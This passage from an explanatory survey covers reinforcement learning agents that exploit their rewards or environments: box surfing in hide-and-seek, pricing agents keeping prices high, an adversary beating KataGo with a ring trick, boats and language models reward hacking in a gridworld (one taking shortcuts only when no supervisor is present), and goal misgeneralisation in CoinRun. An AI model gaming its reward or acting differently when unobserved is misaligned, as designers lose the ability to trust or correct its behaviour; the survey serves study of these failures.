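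This reward has no terms for boxes, ramps or shelters. The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They all ran copies of the same neural network, but each acted on its own observations.

In a game of hide-and-seek, the seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were making a shelter during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn to counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

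For a long time after that, the seekers could not move the locked ramps to the shelter. After about 380 million games in total, they began dragging a box to one of the ramps, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. They then rode the box across the arena to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last stage at 458 million games.

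Box surfing depends on how the simulator moves agents. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, and grabbing a box ties the box to the agent. A seeker that stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward therefore takes the box along. A person who tried this could push only against the box, and the two forces would cancel. Surfing is an impressive use of a tool, but Baker and colleagues list it among the "small inaccuracies" that their agents exploited. Some agents exploited other errors in the physics, and some hiders left the arena, using boxes as shields.

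According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. Baker and colleagues write that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage. They don't cite a written prediction, but they probably would have changed that movement rule if they had foreseen what it allowed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies.

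An autocurriculum is a sequence of ever harder problems that competing agents create for one another. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had introduced the term earlier that year. Box surfing is an example. While the ramps were free, a seeker could carry one to the shelter, so there was little reason to ride a box. The hiders made surfing worth learning when they locked the ramps far away.

### What the stages depended on

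Baker and colleagues plotted three separately trained runs. That is more than most case reports include, but it gives only a rough idea of how often a strategy appears. If agents discovered box surfing in only half of all runs, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing it in all three.

In other experiments, OpenAI varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience that goes into each update of the policy. The standard setting was 64,000 short sequences of play. Agents with half that amount needed about as many games to reach ramp defence, although training took longer. Agents with 16,000 or 8,000 did not reach it within the allotted number of games, so longer training might have been enough.

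The agents also needed information during training that they didn't have during play, because their value function used the state of the whole arena, including objects hidden behind walls. When the researchers limited it to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget got no further than using ramps.

Agents also progressed through more stages when the arena varied. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one player and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached only four stages, and single players only two. Some hiders in these simpler arenas never built forts and instead ran around carrying boxes as shields. Random layouts probably make learning easier by producing some games in which a shelter is nearly complete at the start, so a lucky push is enough to earn the reward.

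In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of a room and rewarded the seekers for collecting them. The hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers called this "completely surprising". They had penalized hiders for going too near the walls after the preparation phase. When they removed this penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half the time, and when they applied it throughout the game, the hiders took twice as long but still learned it.

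The trap protects the food very well, so it is a failure only if the designer wanted a large fort. This experiment is also better evidence of surprise than box surfing, because the researchers had designed the game to produce a particular behaviour.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use objects without competition. They rewarded some agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach called intrinsic motivation. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted towards unfamiliarity, but much less when everything they observed counted. The designer therefore had to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas competition directed agents towards the boxes without that choice. The comparison measured movement, though, and an agent can move a box a long way without doing anything useful with it.

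The agents' skills were rather narrow. Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained with intrinsic motivation. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the intrinsically motivated agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

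Agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages on the tasks that involved moving boxes into place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were too entangled to reuse easily. A person who had learned to build forts would presumably find the new shelter task easy, so these results are a good reason not to assume that the agents in the videos understand what they are doing as a person would.

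Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that its methods were not groundbreaking and that the result was hardly surprising after earlier successes in video games. Baker and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and thought their arena would probably not produce a seventh stage.

### Pricing agents that kept prices high

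In hide-and-seek, one side's gain is the other's loss, but firms in a market can all earn more if none of them undercuts the others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple agents would learn to avoid undercutting each other. Each agent set the price for one of two simulated firms that sold similar products, choosing from 15 prices in each period, and its reward was that firm's profit. The agents had access only to the previous period's prices and couldn't communicate.

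A unit costs 1 to produce. The study's demand formula gives the following profits per period, rounded to two decimals:

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.473 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A cuts its price to about 1.66 and B stays at 1.925 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, so neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, firm A can gain about 0.07 by undercutting. But if both firms respond by charging the competitive price in the next period, A earns about 0.11 less in that period than if it had not undercut. The threat of even one period of low prices can therefore make undercutting unprofitable.

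The agents used Q-learning, which resembles the method of the tic-tac-toe program. Each agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every combination of the previous two prices and its own next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After choosing price *a* in situation *s*, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × best Q in the next situation]

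The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount rate γ was 0.95. The agents first chose prices at random, then gradually explored less.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule and ran 1,000 sessions of each. On average, the firms earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. At the main settings, the figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

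Agents that set high prices may have learned to collude, or they may have failed to notice that a lower price would earn more. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents' behavior had settled, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and over the next five to seven periods both usually returned to their earlier prices. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that had cut its price first ended up with less profit overall. Agents that couldn't remember past prices, or that cared little about future profit, priced much closer to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting.

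Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenge the conclusion that pricing agents learn to punish rivals for cutting prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, turned learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The original result held up. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price also fell, in 960 pairs. If the agents had learned to punish cheating, there would be no obvious reason for them to respond this way to a higher price. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) had also suggested that such agents may just be returning to their usual prices after a disturbance.

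With learning off, the two tables determine the next pair of prices from the last one, so the researchers could trace where each of the 225 possible price pairs led. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every starting price pair led to the same final price or repeating cycle, so the prices would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as evidence that the agents restart cooperation after any deviation.

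Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested more directly whether undercutting is unprofitable. They calculated each agent's best possible plan against its partner's fixed policy, including plans that keep deviating for many periods. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's actual behaviour. In five pairs trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. They also matched the agents with a programmed rival that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of agents undercut it.

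A one-period price cut does provoke a costly response, so it is fair to call the response "punishment". But even with this punishment, high prices are the best choice for almost none of the agents. They keep charging them because they stopped exploring before they found anything better. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms lock in high prices because they never learn the value of undercutting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that some economists consider the reason for the high prices secondary, since customers pay them either way.

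### Would it happen in a real market?

The most obvious objection is that the agents learn too slowly. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' agents took about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change an hour, an interval cited in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a million periods would take 114 years. That study replaces Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a more modern method, to address the problem. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start rising long before learning finishes and that a firm could train its agent in a simulation first.

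Training in advance only helps if the agent can cooperate with a rival it has never met. In two studies, the high prices that pairs of agents had learned to charge mostly didn't carry over to new partners. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly gain to about 20%, then recovered much of that drop in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that when agents met new partners with learning off, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%.

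The market in these studies is also very simple. Both firms use the same algorithm, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that real firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Having only 15 prices to choose from also makes coordination easier. With 100 prices and the same amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs got only 24% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues' agents still earned 70% of the extra profit with 100 prices, but Calvano and colleagues measured profit instead of price and let the agents train until they settled.

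### Trading agents that learned to be cautious

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) moved the experiment to a simulated financial market, where a million trades can take far less time. Several Q-learning agents know what an asset is worth and earn a reward for trading profit. Each earns more when they all hold back, because if they all trade aggressively, the price quickly reveals what they know and their advantage disappears.

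The agents learned to hold back in one of two ways. In markets with little random trading and prices that respond weakly to an asset's true value, they traded cautiously until the price moved far from its usual level, then traded aggressively for a while. Dou and colleagues interpret this as a threat that deters the other agents, similar to the punishment in the pricing study.

In other markets the agents became cautious because of a flaw in learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". In an invented example, cautious trading always pays 1, while aggressive trading pays −2 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. An agent starts with correct estimates of both averages, and after each trade it moves its estimate for that strategy halfway towards the result. If the first aggressive trade loses, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to −0.25, and the agent switches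 to caution. If the first trade wins, the estimate rises to 3.25, but a loss on the next trade lowers it to about 0.6, and the agent still switches. Once it stops trading aggressively, it gets no new results that could correct the low estimate.

An agent that has good luck keeps trading and eventually has a loss, but one that has bad luck can give up permanently. If the agent moved its estimate only a twentieth of the way each time, it would give up only after four losses in a row at the start. In line with this, Dou and colleagues found that profits from this kind of collusion were higher when agents forgot old experience faster.

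The researchers describe their study as a proof of concept. Their agents all used the same algorithm with identical settings and remembered only one period. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", since the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the second route, where each agent earns more only because they have all made the same mistake.

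### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

An agent can also train against an opponent that doesn't learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that earned reward only for beating a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary started with random network weights and first played earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

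Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It exploited the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, which give no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. KataGo passed when it had practically won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The researchers stopped this by preventing KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

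Researchers repeated the training against a repaired version of the Go program KataGo, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a level of search that made KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

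The adversary plays Go poorly overall, and amateurs beat it easily. It resembles the tic-tac-toe program that learned traps for one weak opponent, except that the adversary's opponent could beat any professional. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick. Playing online without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several strong programs. This is strong evidence of a general weakness, since one lucky sequence of moves wouldn't work for different players against different programs.

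KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, a version of the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program at the search level where the adversary had earlier won 97%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained on more such positions, and tested two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. For the other, the team trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

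| Defence | Attacker's wins | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last-round attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% as much computing as the defender, but it won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't legally recapture.

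The defences increased the compute needed for attacks, and blocking a particular attacker took little compute. But the defenders seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general lesson, which amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only meets opponents like itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither side uses. Tesauro had warned of the same problem in games without dice. Testing this explanation would require training a strong Go program against a more varied group of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues didn't do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quicker method that searches directly for situations an agent handles badly, without training an adversary.

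### What competition adds to a fixed task

A competing agent's best strategy changes whenever its opponent learns something, whereas in a fixed task such as the boat race it stays the same throughout training. An agent that has stopped improving may therefore have to start learning again, which is how one unchanged reward led first to forts, then to ramps and then to surfing. But competition doesn't guarantee progress. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can keep adapting to each other forever without getting any better, and the pricing agents settled into an arrangement that neither later tested.

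Competition also makes the reward harder to interpret. In hide-and-seek, one team's reward can stay flat while both teams improve. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore had to track how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

A surprising strategy can emerge without two agents that keep adapting to each other. The Go adversary found a weakness in KataGo that years of self-play had not fixed, and KataGo never adapted to the adversary. But the adversary did face a series of stronger opponents, which the researchers had arranged by hand. A similar experiment could show how much box surfing depended on the arms race. Researchers could freeze the hiders once they had learned to lock the ramps away, then train new seekers against them from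 scratch. If the new seekers learned to surf, the arms race would have mattered mainly because it produced those hiders. If they never did, the seekers' earlier experience with ramps was probably necessary too.

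## Experiments that change the reward or the learner

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the racing boat's problem to a grid small enough to work out by hand. They built several such grids and gave each one two scores, a reward that the agent receives and a performance score that is hidden from it. A researcher can change the reward, the agent or the grid and check whether the two scores diverge.

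### A boat race with a hidden score

The boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point at every step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves over 100 steps.

A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. A boat that steps onto an arrow, backs off and steps on again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also half a point per step. Both strategies earn 50 points in 100 steps, but the second makes no progress around the track.

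Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm from 20 random starts and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth. Laps earn exactly as much, so the reward alone can't explain this, whereas in CoastRunners circling earned more than racing. Going back and forth is probably easier to find, since the boat has to learn the right move on two squares instead of eight, and switching to laps after that wouldn't earn more.

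The researchers had built the loophole themselves, so the result didn't surprise them, but a known loophole is useful for experiments. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten agents that trained on the hidden score instead of the visible reward and behaved well. An agent that trained on the visible reward alone discovered the exploit by itself.

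Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same race to language models, which read the grid as text. They trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, all four went back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without this training and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48.

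Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But a lap earns practically the same visible reward, so trying one would have given them little reason to change. Rewarding more varied output made no difference at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one. Finer credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration also failed, though Çağatan and Zhao report those tests for other grids, not the boat race.

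### Larger networks and sudden drops

According to Krakovna and colleagues, a better learner can find flaws in a score that a worse one would miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four simulations. They trained agents on the proxy, measured the true reward separately, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

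| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
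| COVID-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Gives smooth flying too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulation, only the larger networks produced the blocked on-ramp described earlier. Smaller ones let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Above a certain network size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply. The researchers call such sudden changes phase transitions. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen little sign of this change.

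They also varied other things that make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. Larger networks had not caused a drop with the same kind of proxy. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More frequent COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

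Some of these failures are more debatable than the blocked ramp. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a penalty for the political damage of acting before people could see many signs of illness. A public health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy.

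In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so a treatment that uses more than about 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit costs more than it saves. Whether the larger networks' heavier insulin use is a failure depends on if the patient cares more about health risk or money.

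Larger networks sometimes helped. In the Riverraid task with a penalty for shooting, agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score, the true reward. Some agents in this task, however, exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The researchers chose the proxies, so the table's five failures out of nine are not a general failure rate.

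Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the proxy, so checking the correlation would not have been enough to catch the problem. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task.

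Language models can show the same rise and fall during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of a model's solutions that passed a flawed check rose to 86%, while the share that passed a stricter check peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each training update and found that the lower the cap, the sooner two language models went back to cheating. When it made the problems easier instead, one model never went back to cheating, while the other, which solved fewer of them, still did. How readily a model returns to an exploit therefore depends partly on how much reward it can get from correct solutions.

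### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to go right. This earned the same reward as looking for the coin when the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more training on the same levels couldn't have separated the two goals.

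Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from specification gaming because the reward is correct. The circling boat scored highly, but an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the designer has to change the training levels instead of the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often, because many levels leave little room to go around it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

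"Go right" is also only one description of what the agents learned, since they might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. That rules out the wall as its destination, though other descriptions may fit the behaviour equally well.

The researchers found similar behaviour in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

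### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, agents still relied on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

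Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. If these make up 1% of training levels and the reward in each level is at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average by ignoring the cheese. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can therefore produce this mouse.

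Researchers varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three mazes. Ordinary training needed about 10% in the maze with cheese in the corner and the maze with keys and chests. In the maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

They then tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. The mouse that ignores the cheese does well on average but badly on the few revealing levels, where the cheese has moved, so these methods train it on those levels more often. The strongest version produced agents with the right goal even when only 0.001% of the original levels were revealing.

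That version calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside a small maze. A version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. The methods also depend on having some revealing levels to select, or a way to create them.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which wrong goal an agent is likely to learn. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour it had never seen in training.

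The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result.

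Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze with different objects. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so a designer can't assume that agents will always prefer shape or always prefer colour.

### Games that trap learners

Even with a correct reward and unchanging levels, an agent can settle for a poor strategy. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed games whose obvious rewards lead away from the best strategy. They tested 36 programs that plan ahead with a model of the game, running each ten times on each of 11 levels.

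No program solved every level. In one game, the player earns points by eating but dies after eating too much. On a level with no exit, 26 programs reached the maximum safe score at least once. When the researchers added an exit that won the game immediately, only eight reached that score. The hardest level offered a quick way out or a dangerous route to a larger reward, and the programs succeeded in only 4 of 360 runs.

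Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, then tried A2C, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on four of these games, training five agents on each game or level. In one game the agent collects flowers, which start as seeds worth nothing and grow to be worth 10 points. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then dropped as it got faster at collecting them, because the flowers no longer had time to grow. It averaged 229 points, while the best planning program averaged 605.

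In another game, an agent can give 3 points to a banker and get 5 back after 30 time steps. All five agents learned to give the banker the points, run to the far side of the board, wait in a corner and come back when the banker returned. Standing next to the banker would have been quicker. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the run took about as long as the investment, and suggest that the agents had learned to associate the far corner with receiving the 5 points.

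Two other bankers offered larger profits after longer delays, but the agents learned to avoid them. Bontrager and colleagues think a larger board might have helped, because the agents could have found a place to run to that matched the longer delays. Researchers could test this by changing only the board size. The agents' strategy was odd, but they still averaged 70 points, outscoring five of the six planning programs.

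### Changing the reward to find more strategies

Designers can also change a reward temporarily to help agents discover a strategy. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) starts with the stag hunt, a classic game theory problem. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They get 4 each if both choose the stag and 1 each if both choose a hare. If only one chooses the stag, that hunter loses 5 and the other gets 3.

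If one hunter chooses the stag with probability p, the other expects 4p − 5(1 − p) from the stag and 3p + (1 − p) from a hare. The stag is better only if p is above 6/7 (about 86%). Agents that start with random probabilities are usually below this, so they learn to hunt hares and never reach the better outcome. Tang and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient training learns to hunt the stag at most 27% of the time with these payoffs. If the payoff for hunting the stag alone is −100 instead of −5, the limit is about 2%.

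Their solution is to train several pairs of agents, each with different random payoffs, and then test the resulting strategies in the original game. With N pairs, the chance that at least one finds the stag strategy is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is over 99% for ten pairs. The best pair can then continue training with the original payoffs. Hunters trained only with the original payoffs do try the stag, unlike the agent that never tried action B, but they learn to give it up.

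The method also found cooperative strategies in two grid games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players' cells eat one another. Ordinary training missed these strategies, even with advanced exploration methods. But the method needs a reliable way to choose among the strategies it finds. If the original reward contains a loophole, testing more strategies against that reward could make the loophole easier to find.

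Another approach keeps the goal of winning but trains agents to differ from one another. *Diversifying AI* (2023) trained a team of varied AlphaZero chess players and tested them in matches and on puzzles that are hard for ordinary AlphaZero. As a group, they solved more puzzles than a more uniform team, which is a fairer comparison than a single player because any team gets more attempts at each puzzle. The result suggests that AlphaZero's usual training misses good chess ideas, even though the reward for winning is correct.

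### From small environments to larger ones

Small environments make it practical to retrain an agent many times while changing one thing, so these experiments can identify causes that a single case report can't. The boat race isolates the effect of the reward, the traffic simulation the effect of network size, and CoinRun the effect of the training levels. It is harder to know whether each cause has the same effect in other environments.

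Network size, for example, had different effects in two experiments. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's visible reward by 30 points only if a supervisor is present, but always lowers its hidden score by 30. After training, the better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had a hidden score of about 10 and a visible reward of about 25. The 14-billion-parameter model had a hidden score of about 25 and a visible reward of about 40, although the researchers stopped its training before it had fully settled. The larger model still took advantage of the supervisor's absence, but its hidden score was higher, whereas in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation larger networks made the true reward collapse.

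The numbers transfer even less well. In three mazes of the same size, agents needed anywhere from 1% to 10% of levels to be revealing, so we can't use the 2% that worked in CoinRun to predict what share a robot or a language model would need.

Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated world. This is reasonable when the unsafe behavior comes from a loophole in the reward, since a larger world usually has more loopholes. It is less convincing for CoinRun, because a richer world may provide the variety that the training levels lacked. In both cases, passing the tests is weak evidence of safety, and Leike and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

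## Examining agents' internal workings

An agent's behaviour often fits several explanations, as it did when agents ran past the coin in CoinRun. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the game. They can also record the trained network's activations, which are the numbers it computes in a series of layers between its input (a chess position, say) and its choice of action. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 unlabelled activations.

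### Saliency maps

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. One well-known strategy that agents learned is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and hits the top rows. Researchers often supported explanations such as "the agent aims at the tunnel" with a saliency map, a picture of the screen that highlights the regions with the most influence on the network's output. To make one, they might blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this for every other patch.

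Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the tunnel explanation on an agent they had trained. Its saliency map was bright around the tunnel, as one would expect if the agent aimed there. They then shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. An agent that had learned to recognise tunnels should have treated them all much alike, so the original map was not good evidence of a general skill. The agent may still have aimed at some tunnels, because the experiment measured brightness on the map, not where the agent sent the ball.

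In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's own character, suggesting that the agent might use the score to find its way around. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results changed each time, usually because it died early, so it depended on the display somehow. But the maps highlighted the display about as strongly as before, regardless of how much the change harmed the agent's results. Moving enemies nearer or further away also made almost no difference to how strongly the maps highlighted them, although the maps had seemed to show the agent watching enemies that came close.

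The same paper surveys 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probing starts with a concept that people already have and tests whether a simple formula can read it from a network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used it on the chess program that had learned entirely from self-play. They wrote each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. Having both bishops gives 1 or 0, for example, and the scoring code of the conventional program Stockfish supplies a number for king safety. The probe predicts this number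 from one layer's activations, z₁, z₂ and so on, with a weighted sum:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

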